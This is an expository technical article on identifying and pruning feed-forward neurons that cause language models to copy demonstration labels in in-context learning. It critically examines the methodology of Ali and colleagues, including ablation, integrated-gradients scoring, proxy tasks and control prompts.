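# Identifying the neurons responsible for in-context copying in language models

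## Copying from the prompt, neurons and attribution

The prompt "Dolphin: 2, Beautiful: 5, Octopus:" gives a language model two examples of counting the vowels in a word, then a third word to count. The correct answer is 3. If the model answers 2 or 5, it has repeated a label from one of the examples. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) call this a copying error in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, which uses the same prompt with arrows instead of colons. In that study, first released as a preprint in 2024, they looked for a small number of neurons that cause these errors. They expected the same neurons to be involved across many tasks, so that switching them off would push the model towards working out the answer.

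In-context learning means doing a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Each worked example is a demonstration, and a prompt with n demonstrations is an n-shot prompt, so the vowel prompt is two-shot. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) use the term more broadly in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They measure in-context learning as the fall in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. This measure includes the effect of anything that makes later text easier to predict. Copying errors belong to the narrower sense because they need a task with a right answer.

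A prediction is a copying error if it is wrong and identical to one of the demonstration labels. This definition depends only on the output. A model that miscounts the vowels in "Octopus" as 2 makes the same copying error as a model that repeats the label of "Dolphin", and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that some of these errors may come from a misread pattern. Researchers therefore have to examine the model's internals to show that a copying mechanism exists, because counting copying errors cannot show it.

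### Four behaviours that go by the name of copying

Researchers use "copying" to describe several behaviors besides repeating a wrong label. A model also copies when it correctly retrieves a token from the prompt, such as a phone number from a long email, which is what the user wants. Generated text can also fall into a loop, where the model repeats its own sentence over and over, even if the prompt contains no demonstrations. Finally, a model can copy a claim from the prompt that conflicts with what it learned in training, for instance by answering "Lyon" when the prompt gives Lyon as the capital of France. Whether that answer is desirable depends on what the user is after.

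Researchers have studied different behaviours. Ali and colleagues search for neurons that cause wrong labels, and test retrieval separately to see whether their intervention damages it. Work on "repetition neurons" concerns loops, work on "context-aware neurons" concerns stated facts, and much of the work on attention heads concerns retrieval and the continuation of repeated sequences. These behaviours may share mechanisms, but not necessarily. A neuron that raises the probability of whatever the prompt contains would hurt performance on the vowel task but improve it on the phone-number task.

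### Neurons and attention heads

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token of the text, and each layer in turn adds to these vectors. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

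Two kinds of layer do the adding. Feed-forward layers contain the neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the output of such a layer as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i + b$$

Here x is the vector at one token position. The vector k_i holds the input weights of neuron i, and the product x · k_i is large when x points in a similar direction. f is a simple non-linear function, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Its output is the neuron's activation, a single number per token. The layer then multiplies the neuron's output weights v_i by the activation and adds the product to the residual stream, along with a constant b. The number of neurons in a layer is typically four times the length of x, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable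 as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined has 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 in all.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes the usual way to translate a neuron's output weights into tokens, which is to multiply the weights by the matrix that produces the logits. The neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. Most neurons mix several concepts, so the list of tokens rarely has a single theme.

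Newer models such as Llama and Gemma use gated layers, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights and its activation is a product of two terms. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that this activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so the same neuron adds its output weights in one context and subtracts them in another. Such a neuron could promote a copied label on one prompt and suppress it on another.

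A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. At the final colon of the vowel prompt, its neurons can use the "2" from several tokens earlier only if other layers have already carried that information forward. Attention heads do this by computing how relevant each earlier position is to the current one and moving information accordingly. A feed-forward neuron can therefore strengthen or weaken a copied label, or influence what later heads retrieve, but it cannot retrieve the label on its own.

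The best-known copying component is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat". Olsson and colleagues describe it as the second half of a two-head circuit. A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before. The induction head then finds the position whose preceding token matches the current one and copies the token at that position. Induction heads also work on random tokens, so they do not rely on memorized phrases.

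The rule gives the wrong answers when applied literally to the vowel prompt. The current token is a colon, and the tokens after the two earlier colons are 2 and 5 (assuming the model splits the text there). In a task whose labels recur, such as classifying reviews as positive or negative, the rule at least promotes labels from the right set.

### High activation and ablation

Recording which neurons are highly active when a model copies identifies neurons that correlate with copying, but they may not cause it. Suppose the copying error is to output "2" instead of "3". A neuron with an activation of 5, whose output weights raise both logits by 0.1 per unit of activation, adds 0.5 to each and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Another neuron has an activation of only 0.5, but it raises the logit of "2" by 1 per unit and lowers the logit of "3" by 1 per unit, so it shifts the gap by 1 toward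 the error.

Attribution is also harder because many neurons are active at once. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer, and that in at least about 68 percent of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, measured the gap between activation and effect more directly. They picked neurons whose activation separated questionnaire items about one personality trait from items about the others, then forced those activations to extreme values. Classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors shifted to the intended trait in up to roughly 80 percent of cases. The labels the model generated shifted less reliably, by up to roughly 50 percent, and sometimes towards an unintended trait.

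The standard test of whether a component causes a behavior is ablation, which means switching the component off and seeing what changes. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), for example, detects neurons by their activation and then sets those activations to zero, leaving every other neuron alone. This is called zero ablation. Mean ablation instead replaces a component's value with its average over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's value on a different input. Ali and colleagues use pruning, which is permanent zero ablation.

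An ablation needs a control to be convincing. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), the model fills in Sudoku-type number puzzles, and some last-layer neurons appear to commit it to a digit in one particular cell. The researchers took 1,000 boards on which two cells were equally ready to fill and mean-ablated the neurons for one of them. In that cell, the probability of the correct digit fell by 0.59 and the logit fell by 11.4. The logit for the other cell rose by only 0.66, whereas general damage to the model would have affected both cells.

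The replacement value matters because the rest of the network processes it as a signal. Zero is an arbitrary value for most components, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, and need not signal an absence of information. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) point out that ablation deletes the information a component carried and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To estimate the share of each effect, they searched for the constant that did the least damage. On a small task of completing sentences with the right name, they found that most of the apparent importance of the median attention head or feed-forward block came from the replacement value. Ablating it with the best constant did only 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation.

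Zero and mean ablation look more reliable in other comparisons, though these concern attention components. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the same five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school mathematics by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the attention units in Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy fell from 60 percent to 48 with zero ablation and 50 with mean ablation, but to between 18 and 27 when the units' values were replaced with values from random inputs.

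Mean ablation removes what varies across the reference inputs and keeps what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If a neuron increased copying by the same amount on every two-shot prompt, and the mean was taken over two-shot prompts, mean ablation would preserve that effect, while zero ablation would remove it.

Redundancy can make either method miss a cause. If several components can each produce a copied label, ablating one of them may change nothing because the others still produce it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) formalizes this with a case where inserting the activity of any one such component from another input can flip the output, although removing that component alone does not. A null result from ablating a single neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron plays no part.

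### Integrated gradients

Ablating tens of thousands of neurons one at a time is slow, so researchers often rank them first with an attribution method, which divides an output value among the parts that produced it. The simplest such method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. It fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. For a function F, an input x and a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of a signal, the credit of the i-th input is

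$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the actual input (α = 1), then multiplies this average by the difference between the input and the baseline.

For example, the function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 3. The gradient at 3 is 0, so the simple method gives x no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 3 raises the output from 0 to 1. Along that path, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1/3. Integrated gradients multiply this average by the change in x, which gives 3 × 1/3 = 1, the whole change in the output.

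The credits of all inputs always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and comparing the total credit with F(x) − F(x′) shows how large the error is. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5 percent. In the example above, 20 equal steps put six points on the slope and fourteen on the flat part, which gives a total of 0.9 instead of 1.

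The attribution depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 2 instead of 0, x gets no credit, because the function is already flat there. With one input and a zero baseline, integrated gradients equal the effect of zero ablation, but with several inputs the two can differ. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients assign the entire output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. Zero ablation of either input brings the output to 0, so each appears fully responsible. Sundararajan and colleagues also discuss the Shapley-Shubik method, which assigns half the output to each input. They acknowledge that preferring its answer or that of integrated gradients is somewhat subjective. To apply integrated gradients to neurons, researchers treat a neuron's value as the input.

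### Prompts, target and cut-off

Anyone searching for the neurons responsible for in-context copying must choose which prompts to run, which output quantity to explain, and what score a neuron needs to be included.

A neuron's activation varies from prompt to prompt, so any score summarizes its activation over a chosen set of prompts. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, makes this point about neurons that respond to elements of Python code. A neuron's usual level of activation on the same word can differ between the first line of a short prompt and twenty lines into a long one, so Wilam tests whether lengthening a prompt changes the reading. For copying, adding demonstrations both lengthens the prompt and increases the number of labels available to copy.

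A neuron's measured contribution depends on the output quantity, or target, used to measure it. For example, a neuron might make a digit more likely to come next, raising the probability of "2" from 0.30 to 0.40 and that of "3" from 0.20 to 0.30. If these digits are the copied and true labels, the neuron's contribution is 0.10 when the target is the copied label's probability, but zero when the target is that probability minus the true label's, because both rise by the same amount.

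Attribution gives every neuron a score, but no natural boundary in the scores separates copying neurons from the rest. Harada and Hamada used the top 1,000 neurons per trait to find which layers they lie in, the top 10 percent to compare traits, and the top 30 percent to intervene. In a model with 65,536 neurons, a cut-off of 5 percent would return about 3,300 neurons whether or not the behaviour has anything to do with neurons. Two lists of that size drawn at random would share about 5 percent of their members, so the overlap between two searches is evidence that they agree only if it exceeds that figure.

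## A proxy task that provokes copying: vowel counting

To score neurons for copying, Ali and colleagues needed prompts on which a model copies, together with the right answer to each. They took these from vowel counting, an artificial proxy task used only to find neurons, rather than from the tasks on which they later tested the pruned models, such as forming plurals or naming capitals.

The researchers used a proxy task partly because people often turn to in-context learning when they have only a handful of labelled examples, so a search that needed hundreds of examples from the final task would be of little use to them. The researchers also expected the same neurons to cause copying in every task, in which case any task that provokes copying should reveal those neurons. The proxy also tests this hypothesis, since neurons found through vowel counting might affect only that task.

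### The 400 prompts

Ali and colleagues drew words from a dictionary, counted their vowels and combined them into 400 two-shot prompts. They used 300 prompts to score neurons and kept 100 for validation, to choose which layer to prune and what share of its neurons to remove. They counted vowel letters rather than sounds, so "beautiful" has five vowels although it has three syllables. They label "Lyon" as 1, so y does not count as a vowel.

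The words have between one and eight vowels, so every label is a single digit. The two labels in a prompt always differ. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists copying as a known bias, along with biases towards the majority label, the most recent label, and common tokens. If both demonstrations had the label 2, an answer of 2 could reflect a preference for the majority label. Using two different labels rules this out, although a preference for the most recent label remains possible.

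The true answer is never one of the two labels in the prompt. If "Octopus" had two vowels, like "Dolphin", the answer 2 would be correct whether the model had counted or copied. Excluding such cases makes every repeated label a copying error, but it also makes avoiding the labels a good strategy on every prompt. A model that guesses is right one time in eight if it chooses among all eight counts, and one time in six if it rules out the two labels. Pruning could therefore raise validation accuracy by making a model avoid the labels it has seen, without improving its counting.

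Such an aversion would lower accuracy on tasks where the right answer has already appeared. Ali and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B on SST-2, where the model classifies sentences as positive or negative. They used equal numbers of positive and negative demonstrations, so the right label was always in the prompt. With two demonstrations, pruning raised accuracy from 0.881 to 0.898. The gain is small, but a simple aversion to the labels would have lowered accuracy.

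Ali and colleagues scored neurons using only the prompts on which the model answered with one of the two labels, so the number of prompts varies by model and is smaller than 300. This selection also leaves no prompts for comparison, so a neuron that raises the probability of "2" on every prompt, whether or not the model copies, can score as well as one that does so only when the model copies.

The validation set of 100 prompts is small for choosing among 120 candidates, which come from trying ten pruning rates in each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. With 100 prompts, an accuracy of 30 percent has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so luck probably accounts for part of the best candidate's lead. This makes the choice of layer less certain, but it does not inflate the results on other tasks, because Ali and colleagues did not use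 those tasks to make the choice.

### Three criteria for a proxy

Ali and colleagues name three criteria for a good proxy task. It should have a clear, deterministic rule that the model must recognize and cannot have memorized. It should lead the model to copy. And it should have few enough possible outputs that copying errors can be detected reliably.

The proxy works only on models that make copying errors, since a model that counts vowels correctly leaves nothing to score. Such models were easy to find in 2024. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to count each letter in 10,000 words. GPT-4o did best, with mistakes in 17 percent of the words, while the four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters made mistakes in 63 to 74 percent. By November 2025, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*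 (2026), the leading chatbots gave the right number of r's in "strawberry" but still made mistakes on misspelled versions of the word. Ali and colleagues worked with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and searching for copying neurons in a stronger model might need a harder proxy.

A small range of outputs has a drawback of its own, because it makes accidental matches common. Suppose that all k possible counts are equally frequent and that a model reaches its wrong answer without using the demonstrations at all. The two labels are then a random pair from the k − 1 counts that are wrong, so the answer matches one of them with probability

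$$\frac{2}{k-1}$$

For eight counts this is 2/7, or 29 percent. But high counts are rare in ordinary vocabulary, and if the words had only one to four vowels, the probability would be 2/3, or 67 percent. Ali and colleagues found that copying errors made up between 38 and 78 percent of all errors on two-shot vowel counting across nine models. All nine figures exceed 29 percent, but only two exceed 67 percent. The chance level depends on how often each count occurs in the prompts, and the paper does not report those frequencies.

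An apparent copy is less likely to be a coincidence with antonyms than with vowel counts, because there are thousands of possible outputs. If a prompt contains "happy → sad" and the model then gives "sad" as the opposite of "tall", it probably copied the word. The larger range of outputs may, however, make other errors harder to classify.

### Antonyms and languages as alternative proxies

Ali and colleagues repeated the search with two other proxies, antonyms and the language a given person speaks ("Macron → French"). They then measured average accuracy on four linguistic tasks that had not served as proxies: turning a present-tense verb into its gerund, past or perfect form, and turning a singular noun into its plural. The table gives two-shot accuracy before and after pruning.

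| Model | Vowel counting | Antonyms | Person to language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.31 → 0.44 | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.31 → 0.34 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.39 → 0.47 | 0.39 → 0.43 |
| Bloom-560M | 0.42 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.48 | 0.40 → 0.49 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.30 → 0.42 | 0.30 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.35 |

The vowel-counting figure for GPT-2 Medium is the average of the four per-task results that Ali and colleagues list. The same calculation reproduces their published averages for Bloom-560M and OPT-1.3B, and comes within 0.02 of the one for GPT-2 Small.

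Every proxy task improved every model's accuracy, but by different amounts. Vowel counting improved it about three times as much as antonyms did in GPT-2 Small and six times as much in OPT-1.3B. In GPT-2 Medium the two did equally well. For Bloom-560M the gains were 0.11, 0.08 and 0.09, but its accuracy before pruning already differs by 0.02 between the experiments, so these gains are weak evidence for ranking the proxies.

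Ali and colleagues conclude that vowel counting is not special and that other tasks meeting their criteria can replace it. But the two alternatives fit the criteria badly, since a word can have several acceptable antonyms and naming a person's language relies on memory. Both still worked, which suggests that the first criterion is not strictly necessary. Showing that the criteria matter would require a proxy that violates them and fails.

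Ali and colleagues also conclude that the method finds copying neurons whichever task is used to search for them. The gains alone do not establish this, because different sets of neurons can produce similar gains. Several neurons may contribute to the same copied answer, so that removing any group of them helps. The method also prunes a single layer, and two proxy tasks might lead to different layers, so that the sets would share no neurons. Ali and colleagues report no overlap between the sets.

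Measuring the overlap would be straightforward. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) measures neuron overlap between tasks for a wide range of tasks. It selects the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest positive attribution for each task and computes the Jaccard index for each pair of tasks, which is the number of neurons selected for both tasks divided by the number selected for at least one. It then tests whether related tasks overlap more than unrelated ones by randomly reassigning the tasks to categories 10,000 times.

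A layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, so a 5 percent cut-off selects about 154. Two random lists of that size from the same layer would share about eight neurons, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.026. If the vowel and antonym searches shared 80 neurons, the index would be 0.35, enough to rule out chance.

Even a large overlap between two copying searches could arise because some neurons matter for almost everything a model does. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) selected the most influential 0.5 percent of neurons for each of seven tasks. In two Gemma models, the tasks had at least 5 percent of their selected neurons in common, but in GPT-OSS-20B, the neurons for PIQA, a test of physical common sense, hardly overlapped with those for the other tasks. A third search, on prompts that the model answers correctly without copying, would identify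 the generally important neurons so they could be excluded.

### Wrong digits that only look copied

A model that infers the wrong rule can repeat a label by accident. In the prompt "Dolphin: 2, Banana: 3, Beautiful:", both labels match the number of syllables as well as the number of vowels. A model that counts syllables answers 3 instead of 5. This counts as a copying error because 3 is also the label of "Banana", even though the model applied a rule to the new word.

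A preference for common digits is a more systematic problem. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) gave six open models arithmetic and algebra problems whose answers contained every digit equally often. The models overused small digits, which are also more common in the text models train on. In Mistral-7B, "1" often made up more than 12 percent of the digits instead of the expected 10 percent, and the skew was stronger at the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer.

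Shao and colleagues traced this preference mainly to feed-forward neurons in late layers, the same kind of component that Ali and colleagues prune. They then switched off the 0.01 percent of neurons that most strongly favoured "1" whenever the model was writing a digit. Across four models and four tasks, this corrected between 0.2 and 5 percent of all answers. It also introduced new errors, so overall accuracy rose or fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. Some neurons therefore favour a digit regardless of the prompt, and pruning them corrects some wrong answers.

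The way Ali and colleagues select prompts could bring such neurons into their results. For example, a model might answer 2 to every vowel question. When the labels are 2 and 5 and the true count is 3, this answer is a copying error, so they use the prompt for scoring. When the labels are 5 and 6, the answer matches neither label, so they drop the prompt. Every remaining prompt has 2 as a label, so a neuron that always raises the probability of "2" appears to promote the copied label each time, even though the model never used the demonstrations.

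Some models come close to this when they count letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with no demonstrations, so the models had no labels to copy. The right answers were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3, and accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. Gemma and Qwen models overwhelmingly answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

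Datta and colleagues also found that late layers lower the probability of the right count after earlier layers have encoded it. A neuron that contributes to this would widen the gap between a wrong label and the true one, so it could be mistaken for a copying neuron. However, the claim that the model has the right count needs some caution. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Character Information in Language Models* that word length and similar cues predict letter counts. A classifier trained on a model's internal vectors can use these cues even if the model has not counted. The model itself could also use word length to estimate the number of vowels, since longer words tend to have more of them.

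Errors may also come from how a word is split into tokens. GPT-4o, for example, receives "strawberry" as "st", "raw" and "berry". *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that a model must have learned how many times a letter occurs within each token, or the count fails from the start. The model's answer is then a guess, which may happen to match a label.

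Tokens do carry some information about spelling, though. Acharya and colleagues could recover a word's first, last and most frequent letters from the vectors of its tokens in all 16 models they examined. Fu and colleagues found that counting errors correlated only weakly with the number of tokens in a word (0.14 to 0.30, depending on the model) and more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72), which suggests that models have difficulty with the counting itself. Difficulty with either spelling or counting can produce a wrong digit without any copying.

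Results on other tasks suggest that these explanations are incomplete. Pruning the neurons found with vowel counting improved performance on plurals and gerunds, which a neuron that only favours small digits should not affect. The antonym and language proxies contain no digits. Digit preference is therefore unlikely to explain the whole identified set, but the set covers several percent of a layer, so it could include both neurons that favour small digits and neurons that cause copying.

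### Control prompts

The most direct control keeps the query and changes the labels. Suppose a model answers 2 to "Dolphin: 2, Beautiful: 5, Octopus:". The control could be "Cat: 1, Revolutionary: 6, Octopus:", whose labels are also correct. A model that copies should tend to answer 1 or 6. If it answers 2 again, it probably didn't copy the first 2 from the prompt.

The comparison should cover many sets of demonstrations for each word, because a single pair of prompts is weak evidence. If a model answered 2 on 60 percent of the prompts that contain the label 2 and on 45 percent of those that do not, showing the label would raise the rate of that answer by only 15 percentage points. The demonstrations should also rule out other tasks, such as counting syllables.

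A second control removes the demonstrations and asks for the number of vowels directly. If a model answers that "Octopus" has two vowels without seeing any labels, copying is not needed to explain the same answer in the two-shot prompt. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu et al., 2026) makes a similar comparison for models fine-tuned with examples in their prompts. It measures how closely a model's output with randomly chosen examples resembles its output with none, and treats a close resemblance as a sign that the model relies on its weights.

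Acharya and colleagues observed that without demonstrations, as in this control, larger models tend to continue the sentence instead of answering. Comparing only the probabilities of the digits avoids this problem. Neither control distinguishes a fixed preference for one digit from a miscount, since either a preference or a miscount can produce 2 whatever the demonstrations are. Changing the query word distinguishes them, because a fixed preference gives the same digit for most words, while a miscount varies with the word.

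Shuffling the labels is less informative here. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) compares true labels with shuffled ones and with arbitrary symbols in place of the class names. It also records how often the model repeats the most recent label, which would help detect recency bias in vowel counting too. However, shuffled labels such as "Dolphin: 5, Beautiful: 2" contain the same two digits as before, so a preference for 2 would remain. Arbitrary symbols would remove the preference for digits, but the model could not answer correctly because the true count never appears in the prompt, so the model would not know which symbol stands for it.

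Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid most of these problems in *From Copying to Composition* with a task in which copying and following the rule each lead to a specific answer. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It includes "zud-or-um" as the word for one big "zud", and the model must give the word for many big "wugs". Following the rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The researchers choose the endings again for each prompt from a list of 30, so a general preference for one ending cannot consistently favour the copied answer.

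Yang and colleagues also deleted parts of the prompt to check what the wrong answer depended on. In Pythia-2.8B, a model that usually preferred the copied form, deleting the closest example multiplied the odds of the right answer over the copied one by about 27 on average. Deleting unrelated lines changed the odds by about 5 percent. They did not search for neurons, but the same test could filter the vowel prompts before scoring, keeping only those where removing the wrong digit's demonstration lowers that digit's probability.

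## Choosing the target and scoring the neurons

After collecting prompts on which a model copied a wrong digit, Ali and colleagues needed a measure of how strongly the model copies that they could divide among neurons. They used what they call the prediction shift, which compares the probability of the true answer with the probabilities of the demonstrated labels. For "Dolphin: 2, Beautiful: 5, Octopus:", it compares the probability of "3" with those of "2" and "5".

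### From a prompt to a ranking

The score of neuron j on a prompt p with n demonstrations is

$$\mathrm{IG}(w_j, p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat w_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,\big|P(y_i \mid \alpha \hat w_j, p) - P(\hat y \mid \alpha \hat w_j, p)\big|}{\partial w_j}\, d\alpha$$

Here y_i is the label of the i-th demonstration, ŷ is the true answer, and ŵ_j is the neuron's normal value. The neuron is off at α = 0 and works normally at α = 1. This is the integrated-gradients formula with a baseline of zero, applied to a neuron instead of an input. A sum over 20 steps approximates the integral.

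Each neuron now has one score per prompt. Ali and colleagues rescale these so that the neuron's lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 (min-max normalization), and then average them over the set D of scoring prompts:

$$R(w_j) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{k=1}^{|D|} \frac{\mathrm{IG}(w_j,p_k) - m_{\min}}{m_{\max} - m_{\min}}$$

Finally, they set the weights of every neuron in the chosen layer to zero if its R reaches a threshold σ.

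The formula for a single prompt comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for neurons that help BERT complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", using the probability of the correct answer as their target. They found about four neurons per fact, and setting these to zero lowered that probability by 29 percent on average. When they instead chose about as many neurons by activation, the drop was 1.5 percent. Attribution therefore found neurons with a much larger effect than activation did, at least for facts.

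Both studies use 20 steps, the low end of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. Ali and colleagues cite them for the choice of 20 but do not report checking that the scores add up to the change in the output.

Dai and colleagues scale a neuron's activation only at the position where BERT fills in the answer, whereas Ali and colleagues define w as a matrix of weights, yet describe ŵ_j as a value "computed by the model", which sounds like an activation. The choice affects the score because a neuron uses the same weights at every token. Scaling the weights therefore also measures the neuron's effect at "Dolphin" or at the first "2", where it may produce information that a later attention head retrieves. Scaling the activation only at the last colon misses these earlier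 effects, even though pruning removes the neuron's contribution at every token.

Zeroing the weights may not switch a neuron off completely either. In GPT-2, OPT and Bloom, three of the model families in the study, the layer adds a constant called a bias before the non-linear function. The pruning formula changes only the weights, and if the bias stays, the neuron keeps a small fixed activation on every token.

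### Scaling one neuron or a whole layer

As printed, the formula scales neuron j and leaves all the others at their normal values. Because only one variable changes, the score equals the effect of zero ablation. Running the model once with the neuron and once without it measures that effect exactly, so the 20 gradients are unnecessary.

Scoring neurons one at a time would also be slow. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons, so 20 steps for each would take about 737,000 gradient computations per prompt. Scaling all the neurons in a layer together still gives each neuron its own score and takes 240 computations for the 12 layers.

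Running times suggest that researchers scale neurons together, which is faster, even when they print the formula for a single neuron. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds to process a fact with nine prompts. Their model, BERT, has as many neurons as GPT-2 Small, so scaling them one at a time would have required about half a million gradients per second. Ali and colleagues give no running times for the copying study and do not say which procedure they used.

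The procedures can rank neurons very differently. Suppose that either of two neurons is enough to give the copied label a lead of 0.3 over the true answer, and that the lead disappears only when both are off:

$$\text{lead} = 0.3 \cdot \min(a_1 + a_2,\ 1), \qquad a_1 = a_2 = 1$$

Scaling either neuron alone doesn't change the lead, because the other neuron maintains it, so each scores 0. Scaling both together increases the lead until α = 0.5, after which it stays flat. This gives each neuron a score of 0.15, for a total of 0.3.

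Scaling a layer together is therefore better at finding neurons that back each other up. But its scores divide the effect of switching off the entire layer among the neurons, while Ali and colleagues remove at most a tenth of the layer. A neuron's score can include what it does when the rest of its layer is nearly switched off, which never happens in normal use. Neither procedure measures the effect of removing the group of neurons that the method prunes.

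### How the number of demonstrations enters the target

Ali and colleagues describe the prediction shift in words as the probability of the true answer minus the summed probabilities of the labels. The true answer counts once. In their formula, however, they compare each label with the true answer separately and then add up the results. Without the absolute value, the formula's target would be

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i) - n\,P(\hat y)$$

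so the true answer counts n times.

Suppose a neuron raises the probability of the copied label by 0.04 and that of the true answer by 0.02, and doesn't affect other labels. If the target is the sum of the labels' probabilities minus the true answer's probability, the neuron contributes 0.02 regardless of the number of demonstrations. The formula instead subtracts the true answer's probability once per demonstration, so the neuron contributes 0.02 with one demonstration, 0 with two and −0.04 with four. The same neuron would count as promoting copying in a one-shot prompt and as opposing it in a four-shot prompt, although its effect on both probabilities is the same.

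This does not distort the published ranking, because all the scoring prompts have two demonstrations, so the weight on the true answer is always 2. It would distort a comparison between a list from two-shot prompts and a list from eight-shot prompts, since some neurons would change rank only because the weight changed. Dividing the target by n does not solve the problem, because the true answer then counts once but the copied label counts for less as n grows. The neuron in the example would contribute 0 with two demonstrations and −0.01 with four. Subtracting the probability of the true answer from the probability of the label the model actually copied gives a target that does not depend on n.

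Ali and colleagues give yet another version of the attributed quantity in the 2024 preprint. In the caption to a diagram of the method, they describe it as the sum of the labels' probabilities, without mentioning the true answer.

### What the absolute value does

The formula takes the absolute value of each difference between a label's probability and the true answer's. Suppose a model gives "2" a probability of 0.50, "5" a probability of 0.10 and the true answer, "3", a probability of 0.20. The target is |0.50 − 0.20| + |0.10 − 0.20| = 0.40. Suppose also that removing a certain neuron would lower the probability of "3" to 0.15 and leave the other two unchanged. The target would still be |0.50 − 0.15| + |0.10 − 0.15| = 0.40, so the neuron scores 0 even though it helps the model towards the right answer. With signed differences, the target is 0.20 with the neuron and 0.30 without it, so the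 neuron scores −0.10, which shows that it opposes copying.

The true answer drops out here because its probability lies between those of the two labels. The absolute value reverses the second difference, and the target becomes

$$\big(P(2) - P(3)\big) + \big(P(3) - P(5)\big) = P(2) - P(5)$$

This quantity measures how strongly the model prefers one label to the other. If the true answer is less likely than both labels, both differences are positive and the absolute value has no effect. The true answer cannot be the most likely of the three when the model runs normally, because Ali and colleagues score only prompts on which the model gives one of the labels. They do not report how often the true answer's probability falls between those of the two labels.

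The table compares six possible targets on three imaginary neurons in a model that gives the probabilities above when it runs normally. The first neuron raises "3" from 0.15 to 0.20, the second raises "2" from 0.40 to 0.50, and the third raises "2" by 0.10 while lowering "5" from 0.20 to 0.10. Each score is the change from scaling that neuron alone.

| Target | Raises "3" | Raises "2" | Shifts "5" to "2" |
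|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of labels | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sum of labels minus truth, counted once | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sum of signed differences | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute differences (printed formula) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Copied label minus truth | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the top token | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

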